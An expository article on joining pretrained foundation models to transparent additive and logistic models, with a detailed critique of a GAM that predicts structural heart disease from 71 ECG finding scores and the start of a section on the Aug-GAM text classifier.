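# Pretrained foundation models as feature extractors inside transparent statistical models

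## Transparent models, pretrained features and how they are joined

Some prediction systems join a large pretrained neural network to a small statistical model. The network turns raw data, such as an image, a page of text or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), into a set of numbers. The statistical model, usually a regression in which a person can inspect every term, uses those numbers to make a prediction. Researchers build these hybrids because a regression can make little use of raw pixels, and nobody can follow the arithmetic of a network with millions of weights. Most of the difficulty with these designs arises because only the regression is readable.

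The network is usually a foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term and gave as examples the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. In a hybrid, the foundation model serves only as a feature extractor, meaning that its numerical outputs become inputs to another model. This second model, the transparent component, is nearly always a linear, logistic or additive model.

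### Linear, logistic and additive models

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_D x_D$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the change in the prediction when $x_1$ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. Least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to Legendre and Gauss.

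A straight line is awkward for a yes-or-no outcome because it runs below 0 and above 1. Logistic regression keeps the sum but uses it to model the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a yes. This transformation is an example of a link function, written $g$, which is a fixed function that maps the average outcome to the scale where the terms add up. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts a sum $s$ back to a probability.

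A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the link and the sum, and replaces each straight line with a curve:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{D} f_j(x_j)$$

The sum has one term for each of the $D$ inputs, each containing a curve $f_j$ called a shape function. The modeller chooses whether to build these curves from splines (smooth curves pieced together from polynomials), decision trees or small neural networks, then fits them to the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which the link is the log-odds and every shape function is a straight line.

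Suppose a clinic fits a GAM with the log-odds link to predict a heart condition from age, resting pulse and systolic blood pressure. (The numbers are invented.) The intercept is −2.0. For a patient aged 70 with a pulse of 110 and a pressure of 150, a reader finds 70 on the age plot and takes +0.9 off the curve, then takes +0.6 off the pulse curve and +0.4 off the pressure curve:

$$-2.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = -0.1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1}} \approx 0.475$$

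The pulse curve might be U-shaped, with +0.3 at 45 beats a minute and −0.2 at 70, which a single coefficient could not express. If this patient's pulse had been 70, the sum would be −0.9 and the probability 0.29. Because the terms only add, that drop of 0.8 in the log-odds is the same for patients of every age, but the drop in probability varies. For a younger patient whose age term is −1.1, the same change of pulse lowers the probability from 0.11 to 0.05.

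The plots of a GAM describe exactly how it computes a prediction, as Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) point out in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*. The benefit is easiest to see when a model has learned something dangerous. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer died. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have delayed the treatment that produced the pattern. In an additive model, the asthma term is visible, so a doctor can object to it.

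The plotted curves need careful interpretation, because adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another does not change any prediction. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) uses a common remedy, which is to shift each curve so that its average over the data set is zero and add the amount removed to the intercept.

The problem of correlated inputs has no such remedy. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated data with seven inputs and fitted additive models to two different sets of three. The prediction errors were nearly equal, at 0.528 and 0.539, compared with 0.521 for the model with all seven. One model attributed an effect to the fifth input and the other to the third, and accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer either. Hybrid models are exposed to this problem because scores that one network computes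 from the same image are likely to be correlated.

A model's transparency also depends on its size and the shape of its terms. Lipton doubts that a linear model with enough inputs is any more transparent than a compact neural network, because nobody can hold the whole model in mind at once. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the terms for pairs of inputs in popular additive models are so jagged that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike restricts each pair's term to a simple bell-shaped surface and matches the accuracy of standard GAMs on six benchmarks.

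### AUROC and calibration

A model that outputs probabilities can rank people well and still get the probabilities wrong, so researchers measure the two separately.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) measures ranking, as the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. Suppose three patients with the condition score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four without it score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The patient with the condition scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs. The two exceptions pair the 0.7 with the 0.6 and the 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With several classes, papers usually report the average over the classes, called macro-AUROC. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025), a comparison of foundation models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), prefers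 AUROC to the main alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve, on the grounds that AUROC is more reliable when one class is rare.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 200 patients each get a prediction of 0.10 and 20 of them have the condition, the model is calibrated at that point. Halving every prediction keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but the model is no longer calibrated for those 200 patients, because their prediction is now 0.05 and 10% of them have the condition.

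### Why additive models fail on raw signals

On ordinary tables, where each column is something like age or income, additive models are usually almost as accurate as unrestricted ones. Chang and colleagues compared the two on six classification data sets, and on each one the best additive model came within two AUC points of the best unrestricted model. The gap can be much larger, though. On a bike-rental data set, additive models had a typical error of about 100 rentals, compared with about 50 when the model could include pairs of inputs and 36 for an unrestricted network.

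A raw signal is the extreme case of this exception. A standard ECG has 12 leads (separate views of the heart's electrical activity). Ten seconds at 250 samples a second gives 2,500 values per lead, or 30,000 in all. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* that a GAM on the raw trace would therefore need 30,000 separate curves. With twenty spline coefficients per curve, the model would have 600,000 unknowns.

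A model that adds up separate curves, one for each recorded value, would fail even with unlimited data. The recording starts at an arbitrary moment in the heartbeat, so the 1,043rd value of a lead may be the peak of a beat in one patient and a flat stretch in the next, and a curve for that value has no consistent meaning. Cardiologists look for relations among many values, such as the width of a spike, the gap between beats or a delay from one lead to another, and a sum of one-value curves cannot represent these. Adding a term for every pair of values would require about 450 million terms, and a spike involves far more than two values.

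### Embeddings, freezing and probing

A pretrained network processes the relations within its input and outputs an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the input. The ECG encoder in *LEAP-LLM* (2026), for instance, reduces a whole trace to 512 numbers.

The two standard ways to adapt such a network to a new task are full fine-tuning and linear probing, as defined in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. Linear probing freezes the network's weights and fits only a final linear layer on the embedding. In *LEAP-LLM*, for example, a linear classifier trained on 3,360 traces with the encoder frozen reached a macro-AUROC of 0.991 on seven classes, though the test was made easier by using equal numbers from each class and only traces with a single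 label. Linear probing is also the usual way to compare foundation models because, as *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) explains, a single layer is easy to fit in the same way for every model, whereas the best fine-tuning settings differ between models and take a lot of computing to find.

How much freezing a network reduces performance depends on the network and the task. In *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026), four ECG foundation models averaged a macro-AUROC of 0.825 with linear probing and 0.904 with fine-tuning. For the model in *HEART* (2026), the two AUROCs are close. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing when the new data differ a lot from the training data and the pretrained features were already good. As a compromise, they suggest fitting the linear layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

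Another risk of freezing is that the embedding may lack information the task needs. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, made tiny alterations to chest X-rays and tested whether a linear probe could tell altered images from clean ones. On the embedding of the whole image, the probe scored between 0.500 and 0.524, which is about chance. On the features for just the altered patch, taken from the same run of the network, it scored close to 1. The signal is lost when the network pools its patches into one vector, and no regression fitted afterwards can recover it. The usual benchmarks would not have exposed the problem, because the same embeddings did passably to well (0.642 to 0.913) on diseases that show in the overall anatomy.

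### Simple without being readable

A linear layer on 512 numbers is one of the simplest models, but it is almost useless as an explanation because it lacks what Lipton calls decomposability. In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, which rules out anonymous features however simple the formula is. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts linear and additive models as decomposable, but the inputs to its models are table columns. The 212th coordinate of an embedding has no name, so its coefficient has no intuitive meaning.

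The trouble goes deeper than missing labels. Take an embedding of two numbers, (3, 1), with weights (2, −1). The weighted sum is 5. Turn the axes by 90 degrees and the embedding becomes (−1, 3) and the weights become (1, 2). The sum is still 5, and so is every other prediction unchanged, yet the second coordinate has gone from a negative weight to a positive one. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the general statement for embeddings of categories. If $Q$ is any rotation, then

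$$(Q^\top w)^\top (Q^\top u) = w^\top Q Q^\top u = w^\top u$$

so the predictions cannot single out one set of coordinates. For foundation models *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) makes a similar point: common training methods fix an embedding only up to an unknown linear map, and any reading of single axes is fragile unless something else pins them down. Once a network is frozen its axes do stay put, of course, and a probe's weights are then perfectly definite numbers. They are definite numbers about an arbitrary set of axes.

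One way to make coefficients on embedding features interpretable is to measure texts along directions that represent topics a person can name. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) averages the embeddings of reference texts on a topic to get a direction for that topic, then measures how far each new text's embedding points in that direction.

### The general form of a hybrid

All these arrangements fit one equation. Write $X$ for the raw input, $z$ for ordinary measured variables such as age, and $h_1(X), \dots, h_J(X)$ for the numbers that the pretrained model computes:

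$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid X, z]\big) = \beta_0 + \gamma^\top z + \sum_{j=1}^{J} f_j\big(h_j(X)\big)$$

Each $h_j(X)$ is a latent predictor, an input that is computed by a model rather than measured directly. The transparent component is everything outside $h$. A linear probe is the case where $h$ outputs the embedding itself and every $f_j$ is linear. Zhou and colleagues use the same form to detect heart disease, with probabilities of conventional ECG diagnoses as the latent predictors.

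Usually $h$ is trained first and kept frozen while the curves are fitted, though its makers may have already fine-tuned it on other labels. In an early version by Radenovic and colleagues, a pretrained image network produced 2,048 numbers for each cell of a grid laid over a photograph of a bird. Linear classifiers, trained on labelled bird parts, turned those numbers into scores for attributes such as orange legs or striped wings. The highest score for each attribute anywhere in the picture became one of 278 named inputs to an additive model, which predicted the species.

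What a reader can learn from the finished model depends mostly on what $h$ hands over.

| What $h$ delivers | Example | What a coefficient or curve on it means |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed embedding | 512 numbers for one ECG | Nothing by itself; only the whole weighted sum has a use |
| Named scores | A score for "striped wings" | The effect of that score, which is the effect of striped wings only if the score fits its name |
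| Discovered features | A few active entries from a large dictionary that a second network learned | The effect of a pattern that people name afterwards, by looking at examples |
| Finished prediction | The pretrained model's own probability for the outcome | How much weight that model gets as a whole, with no reasons attached |

Named scores are the obvious choice for many purposes, but the regression cannot check whether a score's name correctly describes $h$. A score can carry information about the outcome that its name does not cover, a fault known as leakage. Calibration matters for the inputs as well as the final prediction. If scores labelled "probability of atrial fibrillation" run at half the true frequency, the curve plotted against them still shows exactly what the model computes, but a doctor will misread it.

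### Explaining a black box after the fact

Another approach leaves the black-box model unchanged and explains it afterwards. Lipton calls such explanations post-hoc and distinguishes them from transparency, because they can be informative without describing how the model works. Common tools fit a small, readable model around one prediction or highlight the parts of the input that influenced it. Radenovic and colleagues object that the small models are unstable and often misrepresent the large one. For ECGs, Zhou and colleagues object that the highlighted parts of a trace often match nothing a clinician recognizes.

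In a hybrid, the curves show exactly how the model computes its prediction from the latent predictors. The network that produces those predictors is still opaque, and someone who wants to know why it gave a trace a high score for atrial fibrillation has to rely on coloured maps and guesswork. But the score is easier to check than the output of a single black box for heart disease, because atrial fibrillation is visible on an ECG and a cardiologist can look at the trace and say whether the score is right.

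## Electrocardiogram diagnoses in an additive model of heart disease

Structural heart disease covers faults in the heart's valves, muscle and chambers, such as a leaking valve or a weak left ventricle. The standard test is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that needs expensive equipment and a trained operator, and many people with the disease never have one. An ECG is cheap and widely available, but cardiologists usually cannot see structural disease in the trace. Neural networks can detect it fairly well from an ECG, but doctors have no way to check their predictions.

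Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. A network scores each trace for 71 conventional ECG findings, all of which a cardiologist can look for in the trace. An additive model then combines the 71 scores with seven clinical variables to give the probability $p$ of structural heart disease:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \nu + \gamma^\top z + \sum_{j=1}^{71} f_j\big(\sigma(h_j(X))\big)$$

Here $X$ is the trace, $z$ contains the clinical variables and $\nu$ is the intercept. The network's raw output for the $j$th finding is $h_j(X)$, a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function $\sigma$, which converts log-odds to a probability, turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1.

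### From a trace to 71 scores

The network began as a foundation model, ST-MEM. Na, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Masked Representation Learning to Capture Spatio-Temporal Relationship of Electrocardiogram*, trained it on 188,480 unlabelled ECGs. They cut each lead into pieces of 75 samples, or 0.3 seconds, hid three quarters of the pieces at random, and trained the network to fill the gaps. Because the twelve leads record the same heartbeats, the network could have filled each gap more easily by using the same instant in a neighbouring lead. To prevent this, they made the decoder (the half of the network that redraws the trace) work on one lead at a time. Any information about the other leads then has to come through the encoder, the half that processes the visible pieces.

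After training, Na and colleagues discarded the decoder and kept the encoder. The pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. On a task with five broad ECG categories, using 1% of the usual labelled data, the pretrained encoder reached an AUROC of 0.815 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.676 for the same network trained from scratch.

The encoder's outputs have no names, so the names come from the labels in PTB-XL, a public collection that Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) describe in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. It holds 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients. Up to two cardiologists labelled each ECG, choosing from 71 statements. Of these, 44 are diagnoses, such as inferior myocardial infarction (a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart), 19 describe the shape of the trace, such as low T-waves, and 12 describe its rhythm. Four statements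 count as both a diagnosis and a shape.

Zhou and colleagues trained the network on these labels with a method that their first author had published with a different team six months earlier. In *Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) first froze the encoder and fitted only a final linear layer. They then updated all of the network's more than 90 million weights, while randomly skipping parts of the network so that it would not depend on any one part. The average AUROC over the 71 labels on PTB-XL's test set was 0.945 with this method, compared with 0.898 with ordinary fine-tuning. Fitting the linear layer first, which Kumar and colleagues also recommend, helped more than the random skipping.

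Despite the average of 0.945, some of the 71 scores may not reliably indicate the diagnoses they are named after. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which drops when a model raises many false alarms, averaged only 0.414. Guessing would score close to zero on a rare finding, so 0.414 is better than it looks, but it does mean that many high scores for rare findings are wrong. Some of the scores have also barely been tested. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate ECG models, Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) count 13 PTB-XL labels with fewer than ten examples in the test set. The label for premature complexes has only one, so its AUROC depends entirely on how that single trace ranks against the traces without the label.

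### From scores to a probability

Zhou and colleagues then froze the network and fitted the additive model to its scores, building each curve $f_j$ from cubic B-splines. These are overlapping humps spread along the axis from 0 to 1, each pieced together from cubic polynomials. The curve is a weighted sum of $K$ humps:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{j,k}\, b_{j,k}(x)$$

A positive weight $\alpha_{j,k}$ raises the curve around hump $k$, and a negative weight lowers it. At most four humps are above zero at any score, so changing one weight changes the curve only near its hump.

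The number of humps comes from a rule of thumb in the statistical literature, $K = 2n^{1/5}$ rounded to a whole number, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 72,475 training ECGs, $2n^{1/5}$ is about 18.75, so $K$ is 19. The 19 humps add up to exactly 1 at every score, so raising all 19 weights by the same amount would lift the whole curve by a constant, which the intercept could cancel. Dropping one hump from each curve removes this ambiguity and leaves 18 coefficients for each of 71 curves, or 1,278. The seven clinical coefficients and the intercept bring the total to 1,286, compared with 600,000 for an additive model on the raw trace.

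Zhou and colleagues place the knots, the points where one polynomial ends and the next begins, at equal quantiles of the scores, so the humps are not evenly spaced. Nineteen cubic humps need 15 knots inside the range, which divide it into 16 stretches with about 4,500 training ECGs in each. This works well for a common finding whose scores are spread out. For a rare finding, nearly all the scores are close to zero, and the top stretch, which starts at about the 94th percentile, can cover most of the axis. The curve there is a single cubic, and most of the ECGs in that stretch have scores near its lower end. A doctor would probably be most interested in that part of the plot, because it applies to the patients who seem to have the finding.

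The fit itself is a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\{y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big\} + \lambda\Big(\lVert\gamma\rVert^2 + \sum_{j,k}\alpha_{j,k}^2\Big)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ has structural heart disease and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 1,000 and kept the one with the best AUROC on a separate validation set. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero, not towards its neighbours. Many GAM packages penalize bends directly, and this fit has nothing that specifically discourages a wiggly curve.

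The seven clinical variables are age, sex, and five measurements from the ECG: the ventricular rate, the atrial rate, and three intervals within a beat. All seven enter the model linearly, so it can represent a risk that rises at both very low and very high heart rates only through the scores for slow and fast rhythms.

Zhou and colleagues shift each curve before plotting it so that its average height over the axis from 0 to 1 is zero. Chang and colleagues centre their curves over the patients instead, which makes the plots look quite different when a finding is rare. As an invented example, suppose a curve climbs in a straight line from 0 to 2. Its average height over the axis is 1, so the plotted curve runs from −1 to +1. If nearly every patient has a score of about 0.02, nearly every patient gets about −0.96 from this curve. That is the normal value for someone without the finding, but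 it looks like strong protection against heart disease. Centring over the patients would put these patients near zero. The gap between any two patients is the same with either method, so it is safer to read gaps from the plot than individual heights.

### Results on EchoNext

The data come from EchoNext, a public set of 100,000 ECGs from Columbia University's hospitals, each paired with an echocardiogram. After the official exclusions, 72,475 ECGs remain for training, 4,626 for validation and 5,442 for testing. No patient appears in more than one group, and each test patient contributes one ECG. A patient counts as positive if the echocardiogram shows any of eleven abnormalities of at least moderate severity. About 43% of the test patients are positive, a far higher share than in the general population, because doctors had already sent all of them for an echocardiogram.

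The main comparison is with the Columbia mini model, a neural network that the EchoNext team released with the data. Its inputs are the raw trace and the same seven clinical variables. Zhou and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions and support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries and let inputs interact.

| Model | Inputs | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
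| Logistic regression | 7 clinical variables | 0.748 (0.736–0.760) | 0.677 | 0.663 |
| Support vector machine | 7 clinical variables | 0.758 (0.745–0.770) | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Logistic regression | 7 variables and 71 scores | 0.808 (0.796–0.819) | 0.769 | 0.709 |
| Support vector machine | 7 variables and 71 scores | 0.808 (0.797–0.820) | 0.767 | 0.710 |
| Columbia mini model | 7 variables and raw trace | 0.820 (0.809–0.831) | 0.789 | 0.708 |
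| Additive model | 7 variables and 71 scores | 0.828 (0.817–0.838) | 0.797 | 0.718 |

F1 combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds, both at one chosen cut-off. The additive model is slightly ahead on all three measures. Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of 0.98% in AUROC, which is 0.008 in absolute terms.

Most of the gain over the clinical variables alone comes from the scores. Adding them to the logistic regression raises the AUROC by 0.060, and replacing its linear terms with curves adds another 0.020. Interactions between inputs show no visible benefit, since the support vector machine, which allows them, does no better with the scores than the plain logistic regression.

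Zhou and colleagues also refitted the additive model on smaller shares of the training data. The AUROC was 0.815 with 10% of the data, 0.819 with 20%, 0.821 with 30%, 0.823 with 50% and 0.827 with 80%. With 30% of the data, the additive model had a slightly higher AUROC than the Columbia mini model trained on all the data, and the same AUPRC of 0.789. F1 fell from 0.713 with 40% of the data to 0.710 with 60% before recovering, although Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic on every measure.

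The two models can also be compared within 16 overlapping subgroups of the test patients.

| Subgroup | Patients | AUROC, Columbia mini | AUROC, additive | AUPRC, Columbia mini | AUPRC, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–59 | 2,124 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.737 | 0.747 |
| Age 60–69 | 1,318 | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.775 |
| Age 70–79 | 1,154 | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.804 | 0.812 |
| Age 80 and over | 846 | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.851 |
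| Female | 2,731 | 0.819 | 0.818 | 0.749 | 0.747 |
| Male | 2,711 | 0.813 | 0.829 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| Hispanic | 1,649 | 0.827 | 0.833 | 0.768 | 0.771 |
| White | 1,569 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.761 | 0.777 |
| Black | 846 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.826 |
| Asian | 153 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.838 |
| Other | 457 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| Unknown | 768 | 0.833 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.835 |
| Emergency | 1,971 | 0.822 | 0.835 | 0.776 | 0.788 |
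| Inpatient | 2,203 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Outpatient | 1,059 | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.645 | 0.671 |
| Procedural | 209 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0.766 | 0.807 |

The additive model has the higher AUROC and AUPRC in 14 of the 16 patient groups. Among patients aged 80 and over, its AUROC is 0.001 higher but its AUPRC is 0.004 lower. Among women, both are slightly lower, AUROC by 0.001. Zhou and colleagues treat these exceptions as ties, which is fair for each one alone. But women are half of the test set, and the additive model's AUROC is 0.016 higher among men, so nearly all of its advantage comes from men. Its largest leads are among Asian patients and patients having a procedure, the two smallest groups. For the 153 Asian patients, the interval around its AUROC runs from 0.779 to 0.899.

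### Four of the 71 curves

Zhou and colleagues publish the curves for inferior myocardial infarction, non-diagnostic T-wave abnormalities, atrial fibrillation and left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened main chamber). In all four, the predicted risk of structural disease tends to rise with the score for the finding, though not in a straight line.

The hypertrophy curve rises, as a cardiologist would expect, but this is a weak test. A heart wall at least 1.3 cm thick is one of the eleven abnormalities that make a patient positive, so the curve partly shows that ECG signs of a thick heart wall predict a thick heart wall.

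The T-wave curve is more interesting, because the label covers changes that cardiologists consider too vague to point to any diagnosis. If the curve really rises because of the T-waves, doctors have been overlooking useful information. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future ECG guidelines might draw on relationships like these, though they call the observations preliminary. Caution is sensible because the other 67 curves are unpublished and many of the scores overlap. PTB-XL groups six separate labels under inferior infarction alone, for example, and Zhang and colleagues showed that different curves can fit about equally well when inputs are correlated.

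### How much better than the black box?

The confidence intervals of the two leading models overlap heavily, at 0.817 to 0.838 for the additive model and 0.809 to 0.831 for the Columbia mini model. This overlap does not establish whether the models differ, because both made predictions for the same 5,442 patients. A random sample of patients that is easy for one model will probably be easy for the other too, so the gap between their scores will vary less than either score. A paired comparison would measure this variation by resampling the patients many times and computing the gap each time. Berger and colleagues recommend a paired comparison for any claim of improvement, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one.

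The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.0055 for each AUROC. By a rough calculation, a gap of 0.008 would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two AUROCs had a correlation of at least a little over 0.7 across the redraws. That is plausible for two models that start from the same traces, so the lead may well be real, but the published numbers are not enough to establish it. Winning 14 subgroups adds less support than 14 independent wins would, because every patient appears in four of them, one each for age, sex, ethnicity and setting.

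The practical argument requires only equal accuracy, because there is little reason to prefer a black box to an equally accurate model that doctors can partly read.

The Columbia mini model is not the best black box, however. It is the small public counterpart of EchoNext, which has the same architecture and was trained on more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.852 for the full model, but on a different test set, so the comparison with 0.828 is only rough.

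The additive model's learning curve suggests that it would not close the gap even if it also had a million pairs. Going from 80% to 100% of the training data raised its AUROC by 0.001. The model cannot use information about structural disease that is in a trace but missing from the 71 scores, however many echocardiograms it is trained on. More or better scores would probably help it more than additional echocardiograms.

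### The curves and the sigmoid

Zhou and colleagues say the curves capture nonlinear links between ECG findings and heart disease. But some of the 0.020 that the curves add could come simply from undoing the sigmoid.

For a rare finding, suppose most patients have logits between −6 and −3. The sigmoid compresses that range into scores between 0.002 and 0.047, while an equally large increase in the logit from 0 to 3 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.95. A logistic regression on the scores therefore has to give the increase from 0 to 3 ten times the effect of the increase from −6 to −3, even if both matter equally for the heart. A curve that is steep near zero and flatter at higher scores can restore the original spacing. In that case, the relationship is linear on the logit scale.

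Zhou and colleagues did not run an obvious control, a logistic regression on the 71 logits themselves, which would use one coefficient per logit instead of 18. Their support vector machine also used the squeezed scores. The additive model does better with 10% of the data (0.815) than the logistic regression on the scores does with all of it (0.808), so its curves need few examples to learn whatever they learn. This fits the mundane explanation that the curves mainly undo the squeezing, but it is only a hint, because real nonlinearity in the risk could also be learned from few examples. The control would be worth running, because if the logits did as well, 71 coefficients could replace 71 plots.

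### An untrained network as a baseline

There is also no comparison of the foundation model with an untrained network. Berger and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the embedding of an ECG network with random weights, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the same structural heart disease label. The five pretrained ECG models in their study scored between 0.72 and 0.81.

Berger and colleagues do not claim to have explained this surprising result, but they suspect that the useful signal in an ECG is plain enough to survive random filters. They also tried 36 other untrained networks. The choice of architecture made a difference, but the baseline stayed competitive with at least some of the pretrained models.

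The regression on the 71 scores and the clinical variables reached an AUROC of 0.808. An AUROC of about 0.81 on this task is therefore not evidence that either the pretraining or the cardiologists' labels helped. A model that adds clinical variables and curves to random features might come close to 0.828, but nobody has published that test.

The random features would have no names, though, and the hybrid is meant to use named features. Training also matters more for recognizing named findings. On PTB-XL's rhythm labels, the untrained network reached an AUROC of 0.787 and the best pretrained model reached 0.968. It seems that a network doesn't have to be very good to detect structural disease from an ECG, but recognizing the findings that would let a doctor follow the prediction takes a better one.

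### Counting the labels

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their learning curve that the additive model uses data more efficiently than the Columbia mini model, because the additive model trained on 30% of the data matches the mini model trained on all of it. But they evaluated the mini model with its released weights and did not retrain it, so they have no learning curve for it. If the mini model also loses very little when its training data shrink to 30%, the additive model has no special efficiency.

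The 30% also excludes the labels used to develop the network that produced the scores. PTB-XL's standard split puts about 80% of its traces in the training set and 10% in the validation set, so this took some 19,700 traces with cardiologists' labels before the network was applied to any EchoNext patient.

| Share of EchoNext training data | ECGs with echocardiogram labels | With the PTB-XL traces added | As a share of all EchoNext training ECGs |
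|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,200 | 26,900 | 37% |
| 30% | 21,700 | 41,400 | 57% |
| 100% | 72,500 | 92,100 | 127% |

By this count, the additive model matches its rival with a little over half as many labelled ECGs, rather than a third as many. The count excludes the 188,480 unlabelled ECGs used to train ST-MEM.

The 30% figure, which leaves out the PTB-XL labels, is the relevant one for a hospital that wants a model for its own patients. The hospital can download PTB-XL for free and only has to pay for the echocardiograms. Once the network has its 71 outputs, later projects can also reuse it without any more labels to train it. The PTB-XL labels should be counted when the question is whether the hybrid design learns more from each label than a black box does.

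### Calibration and other hospitals

Zhou and colleagues describe the 71 scores as calibrated risks, but they report no calibration test for the scores or the final probability. Their training loss rewards accurate probabilities on PTB-XL, but this does not show that the scores are accurate in New York. The PTB-XL traces date from 1989 to 1996 and come from one manufacturer's machines, according to *ECG-image-database*, a collection of ECG images built partly from PTB-XL. The EchoNext recordings date from 2008 to 2022, according to *EchoBridge* (2026). The patients, the equipment and the frequency of each finding may differ between the two datasets.

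Poorly calibrated scores would barely reduce the model's accuracy, but they would still lead doctors to misread the plots. Accuracy would hold up because a flexible curve can correct for most distortions of the scale.

The Columbia mini model shows that a model can rank patients fairly well and still be badly calibrated. Otabor and colleagues checked its outputs for each of the eleven abnormalities. For pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), the AUROC was 0.765, but the average predicted probability was 0.39 in a group of patients of whom 0.6% had the condition. The model's overall probability of structural heart disease was close to correct. Neither result could be inferred from the AUROCs, which are the only measure available for Zhou and colleagues' model.

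Otabor and colleagues ran these checks at a hospital in Boston, so the black box now has an external validation. The additive model has none, and no later version or independent replication of it appears to have come out by December 2026. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single hospital and tried only one foundation model, and that newer ones might supply better scores. Their last caveat is that the composite label combines different diseases, such as a leaking valve and a weak ventricle. The model uses the same 71 curves for both, so a curve could look flat because risk rises for one disease and falls for the other. Zhou and colleagues have not yet modeled the diseases separately.

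## Phrase embeddings in an additive text classifier

The 71 scores in the heart-disease model have names because cardiologists labelled thousands of traces. Text needs no such labelling because phrases are already readable. The classic additive model of text is a bag of n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n words. It counts every phrase of one, two or three words and fits one coefficient per phrase. A reader can see why the model classified a film review as positive by listing the review's phrases and adding up their coefficients.

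This model's weakness is that it needs a separate coefficient for every phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and most of those that appear are rare. In Financial Phrasebank, a set of sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occur only once. The regression has to estimate the coefficient of each of these from a single sentence, and it has no coefficient for phrases that are not in the training data.

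Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, used the language model BERT to get around this. They first called their method *Emb-GAM*, then Aug-GAM, and finally Aug-Linear when they published it in a journal as *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023). Aug-Linear is the most accurate name, since every term is linear in a phrase count, but Aug-GAM is the name used here.

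### One weight vector, many coefficients

Aug-GAM splits a text into phrases and runs each phrase through BERT separately, as if it were a whole text. BERT outputs a vector for each piece of a word, and the average of those vectors is the phrase's embedding, $\phi(x_i)$. Adding up the embeddings gives one vector for the text. A linear model with weights $w$ and intercept $\beta$ then makes the prediction:

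$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y]\big) = \beta + w^\top \sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w^\top \phi(x_i)$$

The two forms are equal because a dot product distributes over a sum. The first form is a linear probe on 768 unnamed numbers, and the second is a bag of n-grams in which $w^\top\phi(x_i)$ is the exact coefficient of phrase $i$.

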